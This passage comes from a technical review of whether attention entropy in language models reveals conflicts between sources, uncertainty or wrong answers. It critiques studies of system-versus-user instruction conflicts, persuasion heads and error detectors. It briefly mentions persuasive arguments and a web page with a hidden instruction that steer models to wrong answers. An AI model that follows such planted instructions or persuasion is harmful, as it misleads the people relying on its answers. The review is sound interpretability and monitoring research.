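| No harmful statement, model mistaken | 3, 5 | 0.11, 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Harm pressure more than doubles the entropy here, from 0.63 to 1.41 nats, so a researcher already watching this head could notice that something had changed. In a real model, the comparison would need a harmless statement of the same length as a control, since the longer prompt alone could raise entropy.

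The rise in entropy does not show which option wins, because entropy would still be 1.41 nats if the two options swapped weights. Low entropy does not show that the answer is correct either, since it is 0.63 nats whether the head concentrates on the right option or the wrong one.

Entropy also could not have led the researchers to the competing features. It is 1.37 nats for a question that the model cannot answer, with no harmful statement and no refusal feature involved. This is almost the same as under harm pressure, even though the promoting and suppressing interactions that nearly cancel under harm pressure are both absent for the unanswerable question.

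Entropy would also be a poor guide to whether an intervention had worked. Both interventions in the table put the right option clearly ahead, but removing the refusal feature lowers entropy to 0.63, while making the wrong option look harmful raises it to 1.49. The second works by lowering the wrong option's score, which leaves more of the weight on the eight other tokens. Calculating entropy over only the two options solves this, giving 0.37 for both interventions. But this requires knowing in advance which tokens compete, and the result still doesn't distinguish a conflict from ignorance or a correct choice from a mistaken one.

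Entropy could, however, help to explain the muddle if it is measured on each question before any averaging. An accuracy near 50% could come from near-ties on most questions, or from heads that put most of their attention on the right option in half the questions and on the wrong one in the rest. In the made-up head, near-ties would give an entropy of about 1.4 nats on every question. The second possibility would give only 0.63 nats on every question, even though the average weights would be about 0.48 for each option, which looks like a tie.

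## Contradictory instructions, facts and evidence: what attention shows

The harm-pressure study examined one conflict in one model. Other researchers have given models incompatible instructions, statements that contradict their training, misleading pictures and persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Most measured where heads attend or how much each piece of text contributes to the answer. Only one of the experiments below, on misleading Dutch stories, measured attention entropy.

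### System instructions against user instructions

A chat model usually receives a system prompt, written by whoever deploys it, before the user's message. If the two conflict, the model is supposed to follow the system prompt. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of instructions that can't both be followed, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. In other versions, both instructions came from the user and one had social backing, for example from a majority of professionals in a survey. The dataset contains 120,000 prompts.

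Zeng measured how much each instruction contributes to the first token of the answer. Call this token $y$, and let $w_y$ be the direction that the model uses to score it as an output. For an instruction made up of the tokens in $T$, the contribution is

$$C_T = \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{t \in T} a_t\,(v_t W_O) \cdot w_y$$

where $a_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$ from the last position of the prompt, $v_t$ is the value there, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. If $C_T$ is positive, the content that heads copy from the instruction favours $y$. If it is negative, that content counts against $y$.

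The two contributions had opposite signs in 25.61% of the prompts where a system instruction contradicted a user instruction, and in 16.42% of those where a majority view opposed a minority view. Zeng interprets opposite signs as the model detecting a conflict. But every prompt in the comparison contains a contradiction, so these figures can't be compared with a rate for compatible instructions. Compatible instructions could also produce opposite signs, because a rule about length has little bearing on which word should start an answer about Star Wars.

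The results on which instruction wins are harder to trust because Zeng divides each contribution by the sum of the two, which reverses both signs when the sum is negative. If the system instruction contributes −3 and the user's contributes +1, their shares are 1.5 and −0.5. This counts as a win for the system instruction, although its contribution to the token the model produced was negative. The problem does not affect the 25.61%, since the shares have opposite signs exactly when the contributions do.

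These contributions combine attention weights with content, so they do not measure how widely any head spread its weight. Contributions with opposite signs could come from one head that attends to both instructions or from two heads that each attend to one.

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, ran Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user's request is compatible with the system prompt. They measured how much each head's attention weights changed between the two prompts, using the sum of the absolute differences, the cosine similarity, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions. The heads that changed most were concentrated in layers 19–23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 18–22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

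All three measures change when attention shifts from one source to another, but entropy may not. A hypothetical attention head that can attend only to the system and user instructions illustrates the difference.

| Weights on system and user instruction, without and with conflict | Sum of absolute differences | 1 − cosine similarity | Averaged divergence (nats) | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
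| Switch: (0.98, 0.02) to (0.02, 0.98) | 1.92 | 0.96 | 3.74 | 0 |
| Split: (0.98, 0.02) to (0.50, 0.50) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.93 | +0.60 |

All three measures rank the switch above the split, while entropy ranks the split higher. The layers that Wan and colleagues identified may therefore contain many heads whose attention moves to a different source without becoming more diffuse.

The comparison also needs a baseline. A conflicting request is worded differently from a compatible one, and wording alone changes attention. Comparing two compatible requests would show how much of the change is due to the contradiction. When the researchers trained only the layers they had identified, a multi-agent system's accuracy on medical questions rose by 5.6 points. These layers are therefore a useful place to intervene, but the gain in accuracy is weak evidence about which instruction a head attends to.

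Zeng's results suggest a different depth for the same kind of conflict. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could predict which instruction the answer would follow, and their performance levelled off around layer 10, well before the layers where attention changed most. The probes may have detected the type of instruction rather than a decision. That would be enough to predict the answer if, for instance, the model usually follows the user on length and the system prompt on language.

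### Instructions not to use a word

Some instructions conflict with the model's most likely answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway. It appeared in 5% of sampled answers when that probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

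For questions with an original probability of at least 0.8, Rana found nearly identical average attention weights whether the model's most likely answer broke the ban or respected it. The weights were averaged over heads and layers at the position where the model starts its answer. The ban has to mention the word, and Rana was testing whether the model fails when it attends too much to that mention.

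| Average share of attention weight on | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The question | 0.211 | 0.213 |

Across all questions, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. The first version of the paper did not include this comparison. Rana later added it, corrected several other errors and reran all the experiments.

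An average over heads can hide changes in individual heads, but a large change would probably be visible in Rana's layer-by-layer plots of the averages. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer, so one head that moved half its weight to the forbidden word would raise its layer's average by 0.018. Smaller shifts, or opposite shifts that cancel out, could still go unnoticed. The averages also do not show whether entropy differed, because the weight outside these three spans could be concentrated in some cases and diffuse in others.

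Failures and successes differed more clearly in what the model's blocks added to the output. In the last layer, for the same high-probability questions, the feed-forward block raised the forbidden word's output score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The gap between failures and successes was about seven times as large for the feed-forward block as for attention. But feed-forward blocks work on what earlier attention heads have copied, so the difference may have started in attention.

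Rana also used activation patching, copying parts of a run without the ban into the run with it. Replacing one layer's attention output at the answer position changed the word's probability by at most 0.10. Replacing the whole running vector after the last layer raised it by 0.38 in successes, which is the full effect of the ban on those questions because this swap restores the answer without the ban by construction. No single layer's attention output at that position accounts for most of that effect.

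This kind of failure may not involve a routing conflict. The instruction counts against the word, and the model's learned tendencies make it more likely, but neither has to change which tokens an attention head attends to.

### Context against memorised facts

The same difficulty arises when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, for example by stating that the capital of Poland is London before asking for Poland's capital. The memorised answer, "Warsaw", does not appear in the prompt. A head could still retrieve it by attending to the token "Poland" if earlier layers have added it to that token's representation, or a feed-forward block could supply it without any head retrieving it. In the second case, no set of attention weights covers both sources.

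*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, described earlier, sorts heads into memory heads and context heads. However, Li and others (2025), cited in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), found that the two kinds of head can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of intervening on several heads are not always additive. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) likewise describes the labels as a head's dominant function, not its only one. If entropy rises in a context head, the researcher therefore has to check what that head does on the same prompts before interpreting the rise.

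The results of Fouilhé and colleagues on 31 models matter for any experiment that measures attention, although they did not measure it themselves. They inserted an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question. With 128 tokens of this filler, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In some other model families, the same filler lowered the share by up to 38.8 percentage points. Changing only the wording of the question shifted how often one model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 points, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80.

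The neutral filler recommended earlier for keeping prompts the same length can therefore change which source the model follows. A careful study would use several fillers and wordings and check that the entropy change appears with all of them.

The order of events also matters. Jeripity Venkata asked five recent models 450 factual questions and gave them a sentence that contradicted the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence in 99.1% of cases when it came before the question, but in 85.1% when the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. A test that only put the sentence before the question would contain few cases in which the model keeps to its memorized answer, and perhaps few in which memory and the sentence have similar influence.

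### Pictures against knowledge

With images, both sources can be easier to locate. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The researchers asked each model either what colour the strawberry in the picture is or what colour a strawberry usually is. When the question was about the usual colour, accuracy was above 91% with ordinary pictures but 18% to 56% with recoloured ones, because the models often named the colour in the picture.

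For the detailed analysis, the researchers kept only the pictures on which a model answered both questions as intended. They then disabled fewer than 5% of the model's heads at the last position. This changed between 68% and 96% of the answers based on knowledge, but at most 7.5% of those based on the picture. The heads therefore matter mainly for overriding what the picture shows. The pattern held on a second set of pictures with more varied conflicts, though that set had only 17 to 33 usable examples per model.

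In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, these heads shift weight between image and text, but in PaliGemma they keep between 0.5 and 0.9 of their weight on the image for either question. Attention weights could therefore show the change of source in only two of the three model families.

Even in those two, it is unclear which way entropy would move. If a head gives a share $p$ of its weight to the image, its entropy is

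$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{image}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{text}}$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the split between image and text, and the other two terms use the entropies within each part. Suppose there are 256 image tokens and 20 text tokens, with even weights within each group. If the share on the image falls from 0.6 to 0.4, $h(p)$ stays the same, but entropy falls by 0.51 nats because there are fewer text tokens to spread over. The fall reflects the number of tokens in each group and has nothing to do with how strongly picture and knowledge compete.

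The shift in attention may also reflect the change of question rather than the conflict, because the picture is the same in both runs and only the question differs. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest pairing each question with each kind of picture. Any effect of the conflict itself would then appear as a change beyond the sum of the separate effects of question and picture.

### Persuasion

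The clearest evidence that attention determines which of several incompatible sources a model follows comes from research on persuasion. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families factual questions with four options. Before each question came either a neutral sentence or an argument for a specific wrong option. They studied questions where the argument changed a right answer to the wrong one it supported.

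To find the parts responsible, the researchers replaced the output of one head or feed-forward block at a time with its output from the neutral prompt. Most replacements did almost nothing, but a few heads in the middle layers, which they call decision heads, had large effects. In Llama 3, the most important was head 24 in layer 17. Restoring its full output raised the probability of the right option by 47.28 percentage points on average. Restoring only its attention weights, while keeping the values from the persuasive prompt, raised it by 42.10 points, so about nine-tenths of the head's effect came from which tokens it attended to.

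Sun and colleagues then traced the change back to earlier layers. Heads there attend to key words in the argument, such as the name of the wrong country, and alter a feature on the option tokens. The decision head attends most to the option with the highest value of this feature and copies that option into the running vector. When the researchers raised the feature in one option's keys, the models selected that option more often. Adding random directions instead had negligible effects.

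This redirection doesn't require a lasting rise in entropy. Suppose a decision head sees only the four option tokens, with a score of 4 for the right option and 0 for the others. Its entropy is 0.26 nats. If persuasion swaps the scores of the right option and one wrong option, entropy stays the same. A gradual change would pass through a tie at 2 each, where entropy is 1.06 nats, but the rise would appear only if a prompt left the head near this midpoint.

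The evidence suggests that few prompts leave the decision head's attention evenly split between two options. The head's outputs form four clusters, one for each option, roughly at the corners of a triangular pyramid. Because the head copies options with little mixing, splitting its attention between two of them should produce an output between two corners. Sun and colleagues report that successful persuasion moves the output sharply from one corner to another, not gradually towards greater uncertainty, and that the output stays at the original corner when persuasion fails. They do not report attention entropy, so it could still change moderately within a cluster, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with an even split.

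Their analysis also approximates each score as the product of a fixed positive constant, a query factor shared by all options, and the option's own feature value. The feature values determine which option ranks first, and the query factor determines how strongly the head favours it. As shown earlier, scaling up all the scores lowers entropy without changing the ranking, so a difference in entropy between two prompts could come from the query alone.

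This case fits one part of the definition of a routing conflict well, because the options are incompatible and removing the contribution of the persuasive words moves attention back towards the right option. But one source usually dominates here, unlike in the muddled scores that Anthropic described under harm pressure. All the evidence comes from multiple-choice tasks, including one where a web page contains a hidden instruction to choose that page, so it may not extend to free-form answers.

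### Entropy in misleading stories

Ryu and Lewis (2021) treat diffuse attention as a sign of competition in particular sentence constructions. They draw on cue-based retrieval theory from psycholinguistics, in which readers find an earlier word in memory by its properties, and similar words interfere. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) gives an example in which readers took longer over "was complaining" when both "resident" and "warehouse" had been subjects earlier in the sentence.

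Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, come closest to testing Ryu and Lewis's idea on controlled contradictions. They used Dutch stories written for experiments with human readers. In one, Megan eats one piece of fruit and does not eat another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" makes sense only if she ate an apple before. They varied the two earlier pieces of fruit and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, in ten models. The table gives the results for GEITje, a Dutch model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over 36 sets of stories with the same structure.

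| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Is "again ate an apple" coherent? | Surprisal of "an apple" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | Yes | 3.6 |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | Yes | 4.7 |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | No, but an apple was mentioned | 8.5 |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | No | 17.4 |

Mentioning an apple that Megan did not eat made the incoherent ending much less surprising to the model. Psycholinguists call a similar effect in people a coherence illusion. People read the misleading version faster than the last version.

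Takmaz and colleagues then measured attention entropy in two Dutch GPT-2 models and in EuroLLM, a multilingual model. They took each head's attention weights at the word "again", left out the weight on that word, rescaled the rest and computed Shannon entropy in bits. They compared the two incoherent versions, in which Megan ate a pear. In the medium-sized GPT-2 model, most heads whose entropy differed were in the second half of the layers. In EuroLLM, the largest differences were in the middle layers.

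The paper presents these differences as heat maps, without a significance test or an average over heads. It does not claim that entropy rises when the story is misleading. Takmaz and colleagues themselves caution that diffuse attention need not mean interference.

The position they chose is also a problem, because at "again" the model has not yet reached "apple", so neither story is incoherent yet. The only difference is that one story mentions a pear and an apple, while the other mentions two pears. The comparison could therefore show competition between two different fruits over what "again" refers to, but not a response to the contradiction, which appears two words later.

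The paper does not compare entropy at "again" between the version of each story with two apples and the version with two pears. Before the final "apple", both versions make sense and have the same structure, so this comparison would show how much entropy varies merely because the words differ. The paper does compare the two versions on energy, which depends on how well the query matches the keys overall. Energy at "again" was higher for the version with two apples, particularly in later layers, so with 36 sets of stories, differences between words can produce a noticeable effect in a measure of this kind.

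To test whether the heads with large entropy differences matter, the researchers selected the 25 heads in the medium GPT-2 model whose entropy differed most in either direction. They set the values these heads read to zero and left the attention weights unchanged. The surprisal of the final word changed in three versions of the story but not in the version with two pears. The researchers conclude that the heads probably track what "again" refers to, whether the link is real or illusory.

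A simpler explanation is that these heads copy words from earlier in the text. The version with two pears is the only one in which "apple" has not occurred before, so a head that promotes repeated words would not promote "apple" there. Disabling 25 other heads from the same layers would show whether the effect depends on choosing heads by entropy. The 25 heads chosen by entropy also affected stories built around "too", but there the surprisal changed in all four versions.

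### How much of this concerns entropy

Of these experiments, only that of Takmaz and colleagues measures entropy directly, and it does so before the contradiction appears. Wan and colleagues, Rana and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* measured how attention weights shift or how much attention falls on a given span. Zeng measured what heads contribute from each instruction, and the two studies of memorised facts mainly compared answers. Only Sun and colleagues changed attention weights while leaving the values alone, and so showed directly that where a head attends can decide the answer.

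The evidence on location is therefore much stronger than the evidence on entropy, and some of it counts against using entropy as a detector. Decision heads can switch to a wrong option while their attention stays concentrated, and PaliGemma's heads can switch from using the picture to using knowledge with little change in where they attend. In Rana's experiment, even a direct measure of attention to the forbidden word did not distinguish failures from successes.

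No published experiment seems to have measured entropy in heads known to choose between sources, as they choose, with and without a contradiction. The set-up used by Sun and colleagues would need only a few additions. Each question could come with a neutral passage, an argument for the right option and an equally long argument for a wrong one. The argument for the right option would control for the presence of persuasive text. Researchers would then vary the strength of the argument for the wrong option and compute the decision heads' entropy over the option tokens for each question. If entropy tracks the conflict, it should rise as the two options approach a tie and fall again once the wrong one wins.

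## Attention entropy, output uncertainty and correct answers

If diffuse attention were a sign of unresolved conflict, it might also accompany uncertain predictions and wrong answers. Several studies from 2026 look for one of these links. Their results are easy to misread because the studies use "entropy" for different quantities and because a wrong answer can have many causes besides conflict.

### Four uses of "entropy"

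Attention entropy measures how widely one head spreads its weight over the visible text, while predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The two can differ in either direction. A head that splits its weight evenly between two mentions of "Monday" has an attention entropy of 0.69 nats, but the model may be almost certain of the next token because both mentions support the same answer. A head that puts all its weight on the word "the" has an attention entropy of 0, even though hundreds of nouns could follow.

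*Where CoT Reasoning Commits* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures which answer each head favours at each step of a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Its method, Dynamic Entropy Tracing, scores how strongly each head supports each answer option and computes the entropy of those preferences. "Steadfast" heads keep favouring one option, while "wavering" heads have high entropy throughout, with preferences that stay flat or keep shifting. In Llama and Qwen models, training only 30 wavering heads gave over 98% of the performance of training the whole model, while training steadfast heads helped much less.

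This makes wavering heads good targets for training, but it is weak evidence of where they attend. A head that puts all its attention on a token unrelated to the options would have an attention entropy of 0 and could still score every option equally. A wavering head may also have a weak effect on the options rather than support conflicting ones. If the entropy comes from a softmax over the head's scores, a head that adds 0.2 to one of four options and nothing to the others has an entropy of 1.382 nats, close to the maximum of 1.386, even though it favours the same option every time.

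Entropy neurons are not a measure of entropy at all. A neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward block, and these particular neurons raise or lower predictive entropy while hardly changing which token comes first. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how. Before a model converts its final running vector into output scores, it rescales the vector to a standard length. Some directions in that vector have almost no effect on the scores. Write $s$ for the part of the vector that affects the scores, $n$ for the part that does not, and $W_U$ for the matrix that produces the scores. Leaving out constants, the scores are

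$$z \approx \frac{W_U\, s}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}$$

Entropy neurons add to $n$, which makes the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks every score by the same factor. If the vector doubles in length, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. Predictive entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, but the same token still has the highest score.

To test this account, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with its average, once letting the rescaling factor respond and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the factor fixed did not significantly change the replacement's effect on the model's loss. For six entropy neurons, it changed the effect greatly, in some cases removing most of it. The researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

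The neurons in the study are in the last feed-forward block, which comes after the last attention block, so they can make a prediction more or less certain without changing the attention weights that led to it.

Entropy neurons may also have a small influence on conflicts between a prompt and memorised facts. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". In the model Phi-1.5, they set 12 entropy neurons to their average activity. Of the answers that had followed the model's training, 0.4% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that had followed neither the prompt nor the training, 2.5% switched to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Both shifts were larger than in the controls, but nearly all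 answers stayed the same. The model always output its top token, and shrinking all scores equally can't change which token that is, so the switches must come from some other effect of the neurons. Attention entropy at the output position cannot measure that effect.

### Attention entropy against predictive entropy

Li and colleagues compared attention entropy with predictive entropy on 97,995 tokens from solutions to mathematics problems. The correlation was −0.19, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Tokens with more diffuse attention tended to have slightly lower predictive entropy, which is the opposite of what one would expect if diffuse attention meant uncertainty.

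They then split the tokens of each solution at the median of each measure, which gives four groups. The table shows some of the frequent tokens in each.

| | Concentrated attention | Diffuse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Confident prediction | "need", "equation", "because" | "divide", "minus", "simple" |
| Uncertain prediction | "Maybe", "Wait", "Then" | "sqrt", "theta", "However" |

Words such as "need" and "because" continue a routine line of reasoning, and the model predicts them easily from a few positions. "Wait" and "Maybe" come at points where the solution could go several ways, but attention is still concentrated on a few positions. "Divide" and "minus" are predictable even though the model gathers information from many positions. The last group includes many pieces of formulas, where the next token is uncertain and attention is spread over many positions.

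The two mixed groups are not rare exceptions. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation $r$, the share of cases that are above the median on one and below it on the other is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = -0.19$, this is 56%. The real distributions may not be normal, but for tokens like these, diffuse attention is about as useful as a coin toss for guessing whether the prediction is uncertain.

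Selecting training tokens by each measure also gave different results. When the researchers trained a model only on the fifth of tokens with the highest predictive entropy, its average test score was 34.35, close to the 34.39 from training on all tokens. When they used the fifth with the highest attention entropy, the average over all runs, including the collapsed ones mentioned earlier, was 22.10. Training on the most predictable tokens left scores near zero on most tests, whereas training on tokens with concentrated attention was stable.

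The group with "Wait" and "Maybe" is the most relevant to routing conflict, because a model choosing between two lines of reasoning might well produce such words. If so, the choice does not make attention diffuse, at least in the one middle layer that Li and colleagues measured. But they averaged that layer's heads before computing entropy, so the result could differ for a single head or another layer. The words are also only a rough guide to what the model is doing.

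### HeadEntropy and correct answers

HeadEntropy, a method from Ostmeier and colleagues, is the largest test of attention entropy as a warning of wrong answers. Its score is the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which rises as attention becomes more diffuse. They suppose that a correct answer relies on associations that training has reinforced, and that training has settled the attention patterns that carry them. On this hypothesis, further training could still change a diffuse pattern, so an answer that relies on one is more likely to be wrong.

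They illustrate this with a parent who asks whether a child weighing 24 kg can take a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever. The model calculates a dose correctly and recommends half a tablet, but children with a fever should avoid aspirin because of its link to Reye's syndrome. On their account, the attention that connects the weight to a dose has settled, while the attention that connects it to the warning has not. They report no measurements for this example.

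Their test on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B somewhat supports the hypothesis. In all four intervals between checkpoints, the trace fell slightly on the questions where the right answer gained the most probability. On the questions where the right answer lost the most, the trace changed about as much as on the middle group. But the researchers always gave the model the right answer to read, whereas HeadEntropy has to assess answers that the model wrote itself. A model that has thoroughly learned a common misconception could have settled attention and still be wrong.

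The trace, averaged over tokens and heads, is used to predict correctness without any training. A higher value is treated as a sign of error, and computing it adds less than 1% overhead to running the model. The method was tested on three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B, using five datasets. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

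| Dataset | HeadEntropy | LLM-Check | Stated confidence | Predictive entropy | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.693 | 0.659 | 0.657 | 0.609 | 0.719 |
| Combining several passages (HotpotQA) | 0.668 | 0.616 | 0.621 | 0.657 | 0.596 |
| Medical multiple choice (MedMCQA) | 0.806 | 0.721 | 0.689 | 0.684 | 0.596 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.619 | 0.578 | 0.645 |
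| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.376 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.586 |

LLM-Check is an earlier method, and the version used here relies on a statistic of the attention in one layer. Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to newly written text. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how certain it is. HeadEntropy has the highest average AUROC and comes first or second on every dataset, but its scores range from 0.632 to 0.879.

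The differences between models are larger still.

| Model | HeadEntropy | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy is barely better than chance, while predictive entropy does well. Ostmeier and colleagues write that HeadEntropy varies least across models, but its range here is almost twice that of predictive entropy. The average also depends heavily on Qwen3, because three of the five models belong to that family. If each family counted equally, HeadEntropy would average 0.69 and predictive entropy 0.67.

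The result for Llama is a problem for the hypothesis as well as for the method. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the separate values of all the heads reached 0.879 on trivia questions for the same model. Llama's attention therefore carries information about correctness, but the plain average loses it. Perhaps some heads become more diffuse on wrong answers while others become more concentrated, or perhaps only a few heads are informative and averaging them with a thousand others hides their signal. Only the first explanation would contradict the idea that diffuse attention always points towards error, and a breakdown by head could show which is true.

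Across the models, classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset averaged 0.867. Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another did no better than the untrained average, with a difference of 0.001. The pattern of heads that predicts errors on one task therefore seems largely specific to that task.

Ostmeier and colleagues leave the weakness on Llama as an open question. They also note that they tested only tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, not summaries, conversations or code.

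### The length of the answer

They report no control for answer length, which matters because the trace tends to rise with the number of visible tokens. The made-up head from earlier, with a score of 4 for one target and 0 for everything else, has a trace of 0.924 with 150 visible tokens and 0.974 with 300, although the target matches equally well in both cases. This difference of 0.05 is about 14 times the effect in the OLMo test.

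Models that reason before answering may write more when a question is hard. When comparing types of trained classifier, the researchers averaged the trace over the answer tokens, each of which can attend to all the reasoning before it. If the untrained score is also averaged over those tokens, longer reasoning would raise it even when nothing else about the attention changes.

The way the researchers handled long responses makes this more likely. They limited each response to 768 tokens and removed those that hit the limit from the training data but not from the test data. A response that breaks off usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong. It is also one of the longest, so any quantity that grows with length would help to flag it. On the medical questions, where HeadEntropy did well, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 519 tokens of reasoning on average, which suggests that a fair number of responses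 hit the limit.

The results for different models fit this explanation. HeadEntropy works best on the Qwen3 models, which write long reasoning, and worst on Llama-3.1-8B, which writes none and answers in 9 to 48 tokens on average. But it works less well on Gemma-4-12B than on Qwen3, even though Gemma reasons at similar length, so length probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Testing the number of tokens alone as a predictor and comparing only answers of similar length would help to show how much length matters.

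### Hard problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured attention entropy in six language models. They gave each model 200 problems on school arithmetic, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The correlation between problem difficulty and entropy, averaged over all heads and layers, ranged from −0.41 to −0.48.

The researchers coded difficulty as the number of models, out of 14, that solved the problem, so a high value means an easy problem. The negative correlation therefore means that attention was more diffuse, not more concentrated, on problems that fewer models solved.

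The link accounts for roughly 17% to 23% of the variation, and the paper acknowledges that it is only a correlation. The paper uses raw entropy and reports no control for problem length, so if the harder problems were longer, length could produce part of the result. The problems also came from four different sources, and one source could have both harder problems and more diffuse attention. Finding the correlation within each source would rule out that explanation.

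Usama and Chang suggest that diffuse attention makes different models process a hard problem in similar ways, because each head then draws a little from every token. In three of the four domains, models represented hard problems more similarly than easy ones, though the difference was negligible for everyday situations. In arithmetic, they represented easy problems more similarly. Usama and Chang attribute this to the small number of correct methods in arithmetic, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the result.

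Cho, Jun and colleagues (2026) do control for an obvious alternative explanation in *Attention Maps Know When to Think*, a study of images. They asked Qwen2.5VL-7B to find the part of a picture that a question describes. Before the model answered, they took the attention from a special start token to the image, averaged it over heads and computed its entropy in three layers. Entropy was higher for pictures where the model's outline later overlapped poorly with the correct one.

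They also ran the model with and without a chain of thought. Writing out its reasoning tended to help when entropy was high and to hurt when it was low, with a rank correlation of 0.60. A large object could spread attention over more of the picture whether or not it is hard to find, but the correlation was still 0.57 after they controlled for target size. Entropy predicted whether reasoning would help, with an AUROC of 0.870.

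The link between entropy and the benefit from reasoning is partly arithmetic, because an almost perfect first outline leaves little room for improvement and a completely wrong one can't get worse. Anything that predicts a poor first outline will therefore also predict a benefit from reasoning. The result could still be useful, because the researchers' method uses reasoning only when entropy passes a threshold, which happened in about a fifth of the cases they used to set that threshold.

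Neither study tells us much about conflict, because a hard picture may contain no good candidate or two equally good ones.

### What entropy adds to the model's own confidence

A model usually gives a probability for its answer anyway. Attention entropy is useful as a warning only if it separates right from wrong answers among those to which the model gives the same probability. Write $T = 1$ for a correct answer, $c$ for the model's confidence and $R$ for the entropy measure. The question is whether

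$$P(T = 1 \mid c, R) \ne P(T = 1 \mid c)$$

Ostmeier and colleagues compare HeadEntropy with predictive entropy but do not report a test of the two together, so their results allow only an indirect argument. If HeadEntropy contained no information about correctness beyond what predictive entropy contains, it could not rank answers better than the best possible use of predictive entropy. On the three Qwen3 models, HeadEntropy averaged 0.81 and predictive entropy averaged 0.59. Unless their simple use of predictive entropy loses a great deal of information, HeadEntropy adds information about correctness on those models. The added information might just reflect the length of the reasoning.

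*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) directly tests whether entropy signals uncertainty, but for attention over earlier layers rather than over tokens. Its results therefore do not carry over to attention entropy, though its methods do, and they show how easily a study of this kind can mislead in either direction.

The researchers trained small image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images. They trained every combination of two model designs, the two datasets, two variants of the attention over layers and three random starting points, which made 24 runs. For the first check, they added six single runs of a third design.

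For that check, they sorted 10,000 test pictures into 15 bins by the model's confidence. Within each bin, they compared accuracy between the third of pictures with the lowest entropy and the third with the highest, then took the largest gap across the bins. They shuffled the entropy values within each bin 5,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a gap that large. Two of the 30 runs had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 (0.038 and 0.049), where chance alone would give 1.5 on average. Neither came close to 0.0017, the threshold that corrects for running 30 tests. When the researchers repeated those two runs from other random starting points, the p-values ranged from 0.477 to 0.927.

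They then trained small models to predict whether the classifier was right. The first received the classifier's confidence and the entropy of every layer. The second received the same confidence but the entropies of another picture chosen at random, and the third received the confidence alone. The table compares the first model with the other two by log-loss, which penalizes giving low probability to what happened, so lower is better.

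| Real entropies compared with | Difference in log-loss (thousandths of a nat) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled entropies | −0.30 | −0.54 to −0.10 |
| Confidence alone | +1.28 | +0.45 to +2.36 |

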